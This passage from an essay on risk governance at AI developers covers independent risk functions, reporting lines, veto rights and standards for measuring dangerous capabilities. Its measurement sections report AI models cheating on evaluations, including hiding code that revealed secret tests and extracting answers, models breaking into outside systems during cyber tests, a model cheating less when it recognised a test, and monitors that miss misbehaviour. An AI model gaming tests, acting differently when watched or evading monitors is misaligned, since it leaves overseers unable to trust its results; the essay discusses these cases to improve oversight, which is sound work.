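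Large technology companies usually have a risk team already, but when Schuett wrote in 2022 these teams dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits. He would rather widen their job than set up a separate AI risk team, again to avoid diluting responsibility. Smaller research companies usually had no risk team, but they could create one or give the work to staff in other teams. For the third line he suggests internal audit. A large company would have to train its auditors in AI, and a research company would probably have to create an audit team.

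He concludes that AI companies "should arguably avoid" giving second-line work to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams. Many companies have such teams, and they could do the work, but they rarely regard themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that used them anyway might need to run workshops to explain their wider role.

This reason is fairly weak as stated, and it is now dated, because developers have since published safety frameworks and asked specialists to assess models under them. At Anthropic, the subject-matter experts who write risk reports surely know that they are managing risk. People's attitudes can also change once a duty is in their job description.

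The argument against Schuett's advice is that these teams hold most of the relevant knowledge. A corporate risk manager who has spent ten years on lawsuits and insurance can't tell whether a model failed a break-in test because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed. Schuett himself lists technical knowledge, ethical judgment and experience of attacking safety filters among the things a second line should offer. If a company keeps its safety specialists out of the second line, that line may be independent but easy to fool.

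Conflicts of interest are a better argument for his conclusion than the one he gives. Technical safety teams design the filters and train models to refuse dangerous requests, so they would be judging their own work. Policy staff may have a different conflict if they spend part of their time persuading governments that the company's models are safe.

Both sides can get most of what they want if the company transfers a few people instead of whole teams. Two or three safety researchers could join the risk function full-time, bring their knowledge of elicitation, and stop building the company's filters. The safety team would keep its work and remain in the first line. Schuett expects companies to face a choice between hiring AI experts and training them in risk management, and hiring risk experts and training them in AI. AI experts are probably the better starting point for writing measurement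 standards, since a researcher can learn to keep a register of exceptions faster than a compliance officer can learn to get the best performance out of a model. A function of any size will benefit from having some of both.

Good safety researchers are scarce, and those who check filters in the risk function are not improving them. Their knowledge also becomes outdated. Someone who left model development two years ago may not know about the internal tool that raises the score from 31 to 60. Rotating staff through the risk function for, say, 18 to 24 months would help, provided that nobody returns to a team whose release they are currently reviewing.

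### When a safety team builds, tests and approves a filter

Even with specialists in the risk function, the safety team's own work is hard to classify. Suppose that it builds the filter that blocks requests for attack code. While doing so it writes 500 such requests, and the finished filter blocks 490 of them. The team reports 98% and approves the filter for release. Then a colleague who had no part in the work writes another 500 requests, and the filter blocks 390, or 78%. (These numbers are invented too.)

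The filter does well on the requests the team thought of because the team fixed the failures it found, not because anyone cheated. The problem is that one group built the control, chose the test, ran it and decided that the score was good enough. That group did the second line's job of approving the control as well as the first line's job of building it.

Authorities disagree about which line even more familiar departments belong to, so asking where the team "really" belongs won't settle the matter. The OCC ordinarily excludes legal services from the front line. The European Central Bank accepts that legal, personnel and IT departments may form part of the first line, according to PwC Legal's *ECB SSM revises its supervisory expectations on governance and risk culture*. Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if they only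 advise and have no power to decide.

He is right to look at tasks, but the power to decide is an awkward test for a risk function. A risk officer who can reject a badly run evaluation is deciding something, and that shouldn't make her part of the product team. The bank definition's test, accountability for the risk, works better because the officer is accountable for her verdict on the evaluation, while the product and research teams are accountable for the model.

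A workable rule for splitting the filter work is therefore that nobody may set the pass mark for a piece of work, or accept its result, if they built it, operate it or answer for the risk it is supposed to reduce. The rule also covers their managers, up to but not including the chief executive. A checker who depends on the head of safety for a promotion can't comfortably fail the head of safety's filter.

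Under the rule, the safety team builds the filter, runs it and tests it as often as it likes. It should also hand over a list of the filter's known weaknesses, since the builders usually know the most about them. The risk staff decide in advance what share of requests the filter must block, measured on requests the builders haven't seen, and they accept or reject the result. The product team decides whether to use the filter at all, and may restrict access to the model instead, so long as the remaining risk stays within the limit.

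Evaluation specialists who build no controls are natural candidates for the second line, but once they have run a test themselves, another person should review how they ran it. A risk officer who suggests a better design for the filter in March and reviews it in May is partly reviewing her own idea. The company shouldn't ban such advice, which is often the most useful thing risk staff do, but a different officer should decide whether to accept the result. The engineers who maintain the testing software count as first line under the bank definition, because they supply a technology that other teams rely on. The risk staff need to be able to inspect that software, since they use it to check the filter.

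Splitting tasks this way slows work and may not be worthwhile for a small feature. A company could reserve the full split for controls whose failure might take it past its risk tolerance, and let teams approve minor filters themselves.

### Whom the head of risk reports to

A company could place its risk function under the head of research, the chief executive or the board. The head of research is the strongest choice on expertise. Risk staff in the research department would hear early about new models and tools, and a good head of research could tell when a result made no sense. But the head of research also wants the models finished and will have promised others completion dates. The bank guidelines rule this arrangement out, and the EU code's presumption also rules it out for the executive in charge of support and monitoring.

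The chief executive has authority over both research and product, can settle disputes quickly, and can give the risk staff more computing power. But when the chief executive is the one in a hurry, a head of risk who has no one else to escalate to must choose between giving in and resigning.

Reporting only to the board would remove that problem but create others. Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. They can't decide at short notice whether a crashed test run counts as a failure. A head of risk who never attends the executives' meetings may also learn about a launch too late to influence it.

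Banks combine the two, which seems the best starting point for an AI company. The head of risk works for the chief executive day to day but can speak to the board at any time without permission, and only the board can approve that person's hiring, dismissal or change in pay. The mandate should also include regular meetings between the head of risk and directors without other executives present, because if they met privately only in a crisis, asking for a meeting would come across as an accusation.

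The arrangement depends on the board's independence and expertise. If the chief executive effectively chooses the directors, their approval adds little. At an AI company, few directors may be able to follow an argument about elicitation. The OCC's complaint about overloaded bank boards also applies here, so it would be sensible to ask directors to decide the most serious disputes and approve the mandate, the tolerance and the head of risk, but not every change to a test.

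### A veto, a right to escalate, or advice

The mandate must also specify what happens when the risk staff object. If they can only advise, the product team can launch despite their objection. Advising is quick, keeps responsibility clearly with the first line, and may be enough for low-stakes products. But for severe risks, it makes the outcome depend too much on the personalities of the people involved.

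A veto is the strongest protection against a hurried launch, and reviewers for the AI Safety Index have urged OpenAI to give its Safety Advisory Group something close to one. Its defenders can fairly say that an objection that can be overruled does little when everyone above the risk officer wants the revenue. But a veto also shifts responsibility for the risk from the product head to the risk staff. The product head can treat their silence as permission and blame them if something goes wrong. The risk staff also have to bear the commercial cost of every refusal, which may make them more reluctant to refuse.

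A right to escalate lets staff take a disagreement to someone senior to both groups, as in the bank guidelines. The right is worthless if the launch goes ahead on Friday and the board's committee doesn't meet until the following Thursday. The release therefore needs to wait until the chief executive or committee has answered in writing, with a deadline of perhaps five working days so that the risk staff can't delay a launch indefinitely by not reaching a decision.

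A narrower veto avoids most of the ownership problem. The risk staff could have the final word on whether a team has met the measurement standard, but not on whether to release the model. If the research team ran one attempt per task when the standard requires ten, the risk staff can reject the result, and no executive can overrule that rejection. The chief executive may still seek permission to release the model without a valid result, but must do so openly and take responsibility for it. For most companies, this power combined with escalation and a hold looks better than a general veto. A board that doesn't trust its managers to resist pressure might reasonably go further for the few capabilities that could cause mass casualties.

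### One central team or people in each product group

There is little direct evidence on whether a central risk team works better than specialists placed in each group, so the choice depends mostly on which failure a company fears more. Specialists in the groups would hear about a new internal tool sooner, but people who share a team's deadlines tend to adopt its view of what is reasonable. Schuett reports a similar criticism of banks, that second-line staff who are too close to profit-seekers can adopt their attitude to risk. A central team can also more easily keep measurements comparable across subjects. The worry about OpenAI's separate leads for cyber and biological risk was that their measurements would not be comparable.

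A mixed arrangement is possible if the head of risk manages all the risk staff, including those who work mostly with a research or product group. The head of risk hires them, appraises them and decides their promotions. The central team writes the standards and accepts results. The staff placed with a group can explain the standard, warn the central team about new tools and say when a planned test looks too easy, but they don't accept results for that group. This arrangement needs at least four or five risk staff, and a company with two should probably keep them together.

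### Pay, access and computing power

Pay can undermine the independence that a good reporting line provides. If risk staff receive a bonus when a model ships on time, they have the same motive to launch as the first line but know less about the model. Their bonuses should depend on the quality of their work, for example on whether later evidence supported their judgments, and never on the number or timing of launches or the number of objections they raise.

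Company shares are harder to deal with, because they make everyone who holds them slightly richer when a launch goes well. A developer could pay risk staff more in cash and less in shares, but few good researchers would accept a large cut in total pay to do a less popular job. Long vesting periods might reduce the conflict of interest a little, because risk staff would also lose money if a scandal broke three years after a launch.

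Under the OCC's bank guidelines, pay in front line units should also take account of the problems that risk staff and auditors have found, and of how promptly the unit fixed them. If an AI company adopted this rule, a research head who repeatedly submitted invalid test results would earn less, even if every model came out on time. This may improve measurement more than any change to the risk staff's own bonuses.

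Access matters at least as much as pay. In the example with the undisclosed internal tool, the risk staff had a strict rule, honest colleagues and the wrong number. What they needed was a way to find out about the tool. The mandate should give them standing permission to see:

- the complete logs of every test run, including runs that the team abandoned or considered faulty
- a current list of the tools and prompting methods that researchers use to improve performance
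- unreleased models, including versions without refusals or filters
- the computing time to rerun a test when a result looks odd

The risk staff need standing permission because a request reveals what they suspect, and a busy team can take two weeks to answer. The staff also need the unfiltered versions to distinguish a model that can't carry out an attack from one that merely refuses to. The EU code supports this, since its definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

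Research teams have good reason to object to giving risk staff access to unreleased models, since every extra person with access is another way for a model to leak. The European Commission includes an organization's own staff among the insider threats that signatories should consider. But risk staff don't normally need a copy of the model. They can test it through a monitored internal service that records what they do. If security staff still want to deny access in a particular case, the head of risk should be able to escalate that decision like any other.

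### What a company of 50 people can do

A company with 50 employees can't maintain three separate departments, and the EU code makes allowances for small and medium-sized providers. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee. The company needs one person in executive management to support and monitor risk work, but for small providers the code doesn't repeat the condition that this person must stay out of research and product development. The board can provide assurance by periodically assessing the risk process itself. Most companies of this size won't train a model advanced enough for the code to apply, but the same allowances would suit them.

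Where full independence isn't possible, it is worth keeping as much of it as possible. In a company with two model projects, each project's lead could set the passing thresholds for the other project and decide whether to accept its results. The leads would still share commercial goals and might be lenient with each other, but neither would be judging their own work. In a company with only one project, the head of security or an experienced engineer from outside the project could take on this role for perhaps two days a week, with direct access to a named board member.

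A small company should also write as little of its own standard as it can. The EU code encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and borrowing a test keeps the company's researchers from choosing one to suit their model. For the one or two risks that could be catastrophic, the company can pay an outside evaluator to run the test and report to the board member as well as to management. The board member doesn't need to be a machine learning expert, but must be willing to ask about any large difference between the evaluator's result and the team's.

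### Responsibilities for one release

The table applies these choices to the model that writes software. The arrangement is a proposal for a company large enough to have all three lines, and no developer is known to follow it exactly. "Risk staff" means the second line.

| Task | Who does the work | Who approves or accepts it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the risk tolerance | The head of risk drafts it with the chief executive | The board | Research and product heads comment |
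| Write the standard for the break-in test | Risk staff | The chief executive, or the board's risk committee for severe risks | Researchers supply a list of tools and comment on the draft |
| Run the test with ten attempts per task | The research team | Risk staff decide whether the result is valid | Risk staff can see all logs and rerun tasks |
| Set the pass mark for the filter | Risk staff | The head of risk | The safety team comments before anyone has a score |
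| Build and operate the filter | The safety team, as first line | The head of product decides whether to use it | Risk staff may advise |
| Test the filter on unseen requests | Risk staff who did not advise on its design | The head of risk | The safety team lists known weaknesses |
| Release the model when all results are valid and within limits | The product team | The head of product, who owns the risk | The head of risk confirms the results in writing |
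| Settle an objection to the release | The head of risk states the disagreement, and the release waits | The chief executive, or the board's risk committee if the chief executive is a party to the dispute | Research and product heads give their side |
| Review whether everyone kept to these roles | Internal audit | The board's audit committee | All teams open their records |

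## Writing the standard for measuring risk

A measurement standard is the document that risk staff cite when they reject a test result. If the mandate gives them the last word on whether a result is valid, the standard has to define "valid" in enough detail that a research lead who disagrees can find the rule the team broke. The table uses invented details to show what a standard might contain for the hundred simulated break-ins.

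| Part of the standard | Entry for the break-in test |
|---|---|
| Harm and path | A criminal with modest skills uses the model to break into a company's network and causes over $100 million of damage |
| Quantity | The share of simulated break-ins that the model completes without human help |
| Unit and denominator | Tasks completed out of all hundred; the team reruns a task that crashes and never drops it |
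| Test conditions | A version without refusals or filters, on a sealed network |
| Elicitation effort | Ten attempts per task, with every tool on the researchers' current list |
| Scoring rules | One success in ten attempts counts; cheating counts as failure, and the team also reports the score with cheating allowed |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval, plus known reasons why the score may be too low |
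| Frequency and triggers | After each major training phase, before wider internal use, before release, and at least every six months |
| Records | All logs, including those of abandoned runs, for five years |
| Version control | Every result names the exact model, task set, tools and edition of the standard |

Published results have changed a lot because of several of these seemingly clerical entries, sometimes with no change in the model.

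### The harm and the quantity that stands for it

The standard starts with the harm because the right test depends on who is assumed to be using the model. If the user is a beginner, the test measures whether the model makes an attack possible at all, while for a skilled team it more often measures how much time the model saves. If each research group chooses which user to assume, the biology group may study beginners while the cyber group studies experts, and the board will receive two scores it can't compare.

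Naming the path to the harm also narrows what people look for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines eight paths by which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the list focuses on deliberate harm, whereas most of the harm in the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face was incidental. A list is still better than no list, but the standard should require teams to report incidents that fit none of the listed paths.

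The next entry in the standard is the quantity to measure. A single exercise can produce several quantities that support different conclusions. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on hard biology problems in November 2026, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it.

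Medical researchers name a primary endpoint, the one result that decides the question, before a trial starts. Hong and colleagues did this in a randomized trial, published in February 2026, that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. Their primary endpoint was completing the whole workflow, and 5.2% of people with an AI model did so, compared with 6.6% of people without one. A later statistical analysis of the same data pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

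The two results are compatible, because so few people finished the workflow that the first comparison could hardly detect a modest benefit. But a product team could quote the first as evidence of no uplift, and a worried risk officer could quote the second as evidence of 40% uplift. The interval around that estimate includes a reduction of a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial is best read as ruling out very large uplift for novices using the models of mid-2025, while leaving other possibilities open.

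### Units and denominators

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers. Anthropic's internal test CoBench asks a model to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. According to thezvi, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. The company had removed tasks that an earlier model could do reliably. That is sensible, since easy tasks no longer distinguish between models, but it means that Model 2 could diagnose more than 62.8% of the problems in the original collection.

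The choice matters even more for rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cyber tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many with no connection to hacking. The incident rate is about one in 47,000 transcripts for the first search and one in 120 million for the wider one.

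Anthropic widened its search to find missed incidents, and searching more transcripts helps with that. But an incident rate calculated over all those transcripts would be far too reassuring, because in most of them no model was trying to hack anything. A good rule is to divide the number of incidents by the number of opportunities for the harm. A team left to choose its own denominator will usually have a larger one available, which would make the rate look lower.

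### Test conditions and elicitation effort

Test conditions include the model version and the harness, which is the software that passes tasks to the model and manages its tools and memory. Suppose the same model completes 31 of the break-ins with the company's usual harness and 45 with a harness that keeps better track of what the model has already tried.

A company needs both scores. It can use the lower score to track progress under fixed conditions, by comparing it with the results of earlier models that ran on the same harness. The higher score is the better guide to risk because it estimates what a capable user could achieve, and an attacker is free to use the better harness. The company should decide which score governs a release before running either test.

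A model can also seem incapable when it is merely refusing. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

The standard needs a separate rule for elicitation because effort costs money, and teams under a deadline will find reasons to stop. It could require teams to spend as much effort as a determined attacker might, and to report the score after one, three and ten attempts. If the score is still rising at the tenth attempt, the final result is only a lower limit on the model's capability.

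The pattern also shows where to spend more effort. In the break-in example, the model completed 12 of 100 tasks with one attempt each. If every task had the same 12% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have completed about 72 tasks (1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 0.72). With ten attempts and better tools, the model completed only 31. Apparently it can complete some tasks with luck but can't complete most of them at all, so a new tool would probably raise the score more than an eleventh attempt.

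### Scoring rules

The same evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol provides the clearest case of a scoring rule deciding a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

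| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting an attempt as a failure seems fair when the model stole the answer, because it has not done the task. But stealing the answer doesn't show that the model couldn't do the task, which is an argument for dropping the attempt, though doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. In a test of hacking, breaking the test environment demonstrates the skill being tested, which is an argument for counting the attempt as a success.

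METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That approach was reasonable for an outside evaluator. It is less reasonable for a company with a release date, because a team that picks the rule for scoring cheating after seeing the results can choose between 11 hours and 270 and defend either. For break-ins, the specimen standard counts cheating as failure, to keep results comparable, but also requires the other score. If the gap between the two is large, someone should read the logs.

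METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the standard has to specify those too.

### Uncertainty

Even with settled rules, results are often imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. If the standard doesn't require an interval, teams will tend to report only the single figure, and readers will treat small differences between models as evidence of progress or safety.

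The interval covers less uncertainty than people assume. For 31 successes in a hundred tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 23% to 41%. That range allows for luck in which tasks the team used, but not for the unmentioned internal tool that would have raised the score to 60%. In METR's case, too, the 71-hour estimate lies well outside the interval METR calculated under its usual rule.

The specimen therefore asks for two statements. Statistical software can produce the interval, but the people who ran the test have to write down why the score may be too low, such as a tool they lacked time to try. Researchers know these reasons and often mention them in conversation, but without a required heading the reasons rarely reach the summary the board reads.

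### When to measure, what to keep, and which version counts

Tests before release come too late for a model that the company already uses internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might meet the EU code and California law, sets earlier triggers. The developer runs lighter tests whenever effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It runs a full assessment before the model goes on sale and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for the most capable model on the market. METR doesn't present the framework as its own recommendation, but fixed triggers make it harder for a busy team to postpone testing.

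A company needs records to find out afterwards what happened. Anthropic's first scan for incidents relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a break-in from January. It could correct the mistake only because the transcripts still existed. A research team that manages its own storage has good reasons to delete abandoned runs, which are large and look worthless. But a second-line reviewer would look in those runs for a test that someone stopped because the score was too high.

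The standard also needs version control. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the published report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The report had described a change to one benchmark's grading that staff had not yet made when they ran the test, and its summary had called alignment risk "low" where the body called it "very low". Both were honest mistakes, but a reader who compared those benchmark scores with later ones would have been wrong about how the earlier scores were graded.

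The model tested can also differ from the model whose risk is being reported. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR an early version of an internal model that was stronger at AI research than the version it later released as Mythos 5.2. In that case the test erred on the side of caution, but the tested version can easily be the weaker one. When Anthropic reviews a model before internal use, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions.

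Thresholds change as well. The August report contains new definitions of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Some revision is unavoidable as the company learns more, but if the rule and the model change together, nobody can tell which one changed the outcome. Risk staff can prevent this with a bridging test, in which they apply the old and new rules to the same model once and report both results.

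### Counting rule-breaking in a product

Products, unlike research tests, supply a large number of real conversations. Suppose that 200,000 people hold 1,000,000 conversations with a chat product in a month, and that 800 of them break the rule against requesting attack code, in a total of 1,000 conversations. The product team can truthfully report violations in 0.1% of conversations or by 0.4% of users.

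The company can use the first figure to plan its filter and the second to estimate how many people to investigate. The two can also diverge. If users start holding twice as many harmless conversations, the first figure roughly halves, even though just as many people are asking for attack code. A team allowed to choose its denominator each quarter can therefore report an improvement in most quarters.

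Social media platforms settled on a different denominator. Meta publishes the prevalence of rule-breaking material as an estimated share of all content views, and YouTube publishes a similar "violative view rate" for videos. Reviewers label a sample, so the estimate includes material that the automatic filters missed. A count of removed posts would be misleading, because it goes up when detection improves. Views suit a platform where the harm comes from people seeing a post, but they suit a chat product less well. A conversation usually has one viewer, who asked for the content, and the people at risk are outside the conversation. Conversations and users are better denominators here, provided that reviewers also grade severity, since one working attack tool matters more than many clumsy requests.

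So far the example has assumed that the company knows which conversations break the rule. In practice it has a detector, which makes two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is therefore:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

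Solving for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

On another product, the detector might flag 5,000 of a million conversations, or 0.5%. If its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.998, the true rate is 0.003 / 0.798, or about 0.38%. About 2,000 of the flags are false alarms, and the detector has missed about 750 real cases. On the first product, where the true rate was 0.1%, the same detector would have flagged 0.28% of conversations.

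The correction depends on an accurate specificity figure. Suppose the team measured specificity on 1,000 harmless conversations and saw two false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is then about 0.02% to 0.7%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. With 100,000 labelled conversations and 200 false alarms, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between 0.34% and 0.41%, ignoring uncertainty about sensitivity. The standard should therefore specify the size of the labelled sample, which a product team would otherwise keep small because labelling is slow and expensive.

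Counting users rather than conversations raises the rate of false alarms. Someone who holds five harmless conversations has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In the first product, that would add nearly 2,000 innocent people to the 800 offenders.

Real detectors can also miss much more than a fifth of the cases they should catch. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models in two stages, and the second is meant to remove false alarms raised by the first. According to thezvi's account of the company's tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the true alarms for two of the monitors' targets.

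Even an accurate detector misses harmful use in traffic it doesn't run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An error rate calculated on customers' conversations would have been correct but included none of those chats. The standard therefore needs to list every place where people can reach the model and the share of traffic in each that the detector checks.

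### Thresholds, words and probabilities

Prevalence does not work as a measure of the rarest and most severe harms. If one conversation in a million helps somebody build a weapon, the detector above will raise about 2,000 false alarms for each real case, and an average over all conversations will barely reflect the danger. Developers mainly express such risks as a capability threshold, a verbal rating, or a probability with a severity.

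A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. In METR's example framework, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Staff can test this directly, without estimating how many criminals there are. But the threshold doesn't measure how much harm would follow, and some thresholds are harder to test.

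Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI's own contribution. In August the company judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have progressed without AI's help, so the measurement standard has to include a method for estimating that pace, or the threshold will be open to interpretation.

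Anthropic states its overall conclusions about risk as verbal ratings. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than that from its predecessors. The August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic later attributed the change to increased uncertainty after them.

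According to thezvi, Anthropic also said that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating. So its best guess apparently barely changed, and the rating rose because the company trusted that guess less. This makes it unclear whether the rating measures the most likely level of risk, a cautious upper estimate, or confidence in the argument.

A company has good reason to raise its estimate of a small risk when it becomes less certain of that estimate. Suppose it first puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. After some bad incidents, it still thinks this is the most likely figure, but sees a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is about 1 in 900. The expected risk is now about eleven times higher, though the company's best guess is unchanged. Wider uncertainty about a small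 risk often raises the expected risk, because the true figure can be much further above the best guess than below it.

A reader can't recover any of this from the rating word alone. In February Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which stated the level and the confidence separately. In August uncertainty changed the level itself. The ratings also have no published boundaries, as thezvi points out. The rise in April stayed within "very low", while the one in August did not. The meaning of "low" also depends on the comparison being made. Anthropic's February report distinguishes between the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A model could be low on one and high on the other.

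A company that prefers verbal ratings can easily fix most of these faults. It can define each rating as a range of probabilities, for example "very low" as below 1 in 10,000 per year, and state separately how confident it is and what would change its mind.

### Building a probability from parts

Severe harms are too rare for a company to estimate their probability from direct observation alone, which is the usual objection to using probabilities. As a rough statistical rule, after n years without an event, the yearly chance could still be as high as 3/n. Ten years without a catastrophe would leave open a chance of about 30% per year. The company would need about 3,000 years without one to confirm the tolerance in the release example, which is at most 1 in 1,000 per year.

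Some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe are common enough to study. Suppose that 500 criminal groups make a serious attempt on a large company each year, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model, and that one success in 20 costs over $100 million. If the model makes success 1.2 times as likely, it adds 500 × 0.00002 × 0.05, or a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of such a loss. If it doubles the chance of success, it adds a 1 in 400 chance. The first figure is within the tolerance and the second is not, so the company should focus on measuring uplift. This will be hard, because even the randomized biology trial could not distinguish a 1.2-fold increase from a doubling.

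Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models standing in for experts derived these estimates from scores on two hacking benchmarks, and a simulation combined them into ranges. The models are a serious attempt to connect test scores with real-world harm, though the connection depends on expert judgement.

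Anthropic's August report has the structure of such a model but uses words instead of numbers. It divides each kind of misalignment risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For example, severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these as 5% and 55%, leaving a 2.25% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them as 0.5% and 80%, leaving 0.1%. Both readings are consistent with the report, but their results differ by a factor of more than 20.

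A numerical risk model includes only the paths to harm that its builders thought of, so even careful estimates can produce a total that leaves one out. This is a stronger objection to using numbers than lack of data. People may also trust a figure like "1 in 2,000" more than the guesses behind it deserve. But verbal ratings depend on the same list of paths, so they have the same gap, and they make it harder to see which guess matters most. For a company starting now, it seems best to use numbers for the parts it can measure, show the guesses as ranges, and add an explicit allowance for paths that nobody has listed. The total is then more useful for comparing options, such as a tighter filter and a later release, than as a forecast.

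### Why research needs different measures

A prevalence rate is measured across a model's users, and some of the most capable models have none outside the company. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. The risk from such a model depends on what it can do to the company's own systems. A better denominator is the number of actions it takes with real permissions, such as changing code or starting a training run, and the standard should state what share of those actions a person or an automated system checks.

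Leaving out internal models also distorts the overall trend. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

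Capabilities also appear during training, before anybody has decided what the product will be. The break-in test may be too easy by the time a new model is ready. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. The same model can also look like a small or a large step depending on the test. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above its predecessors on a general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but more than 12 points above Mythos 5 on CoBench. The standard for research therefore needs a rule for retiring tests, such as requiring a team to propose a harder set once a model completes 80% of the current one.

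The most awkward difference is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was that this awareness might have weakened the company's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehavior.

In an experiment in the August report, which thezvi describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model often cheated on a coding test, but it cheated much less when researchers presented the same test as a check for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behavior. The presentation made no significant difference for the version without this training. The result shows that one test given in one form can badly underestimate misconduct, but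 not how common the problem is in ordinary models, because Anthropic created it on purpose.

Because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a research standard can require teams to run the same tasks in at least two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and to report any difference in results. It can also require a comparison with logs of real internal use, where the model is less likely to identify the task as a test. Neither method is complete, since a model might recognize both forms as tests.

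METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. When a research team reports fewer incidents, the model may therefore be safer, or the monitor may have stopped working. To find out which, risk staff can plant known misbehavior in the logs and measure how much of it the monitor catches. This gives them a sensitivity figure like the one for the product detector, though the figure is probably too high for a model that hides its misbehavior.

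## Turning a risk tolerance into objectives for teams

With a good measurement standard, everyone in the company can agree that the model completes 31 of the hundred simulated break-ins, but the product team still doesn't know what to do about it. The answer should follow from the risk tolerance, but "at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a very costly break-in" is little help to an engineer deciding how strict to make a filter. Somebody has to convert the tolerance into a number that the engineer can test the filter against.

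Once the board has accepted a risk tolerance, the risk staff work out which test scores, combined with which levels of protection, keep the company within it. The product and research teams then choose the controls, run them and show that these provide the required protection.

### Pairs of indicators

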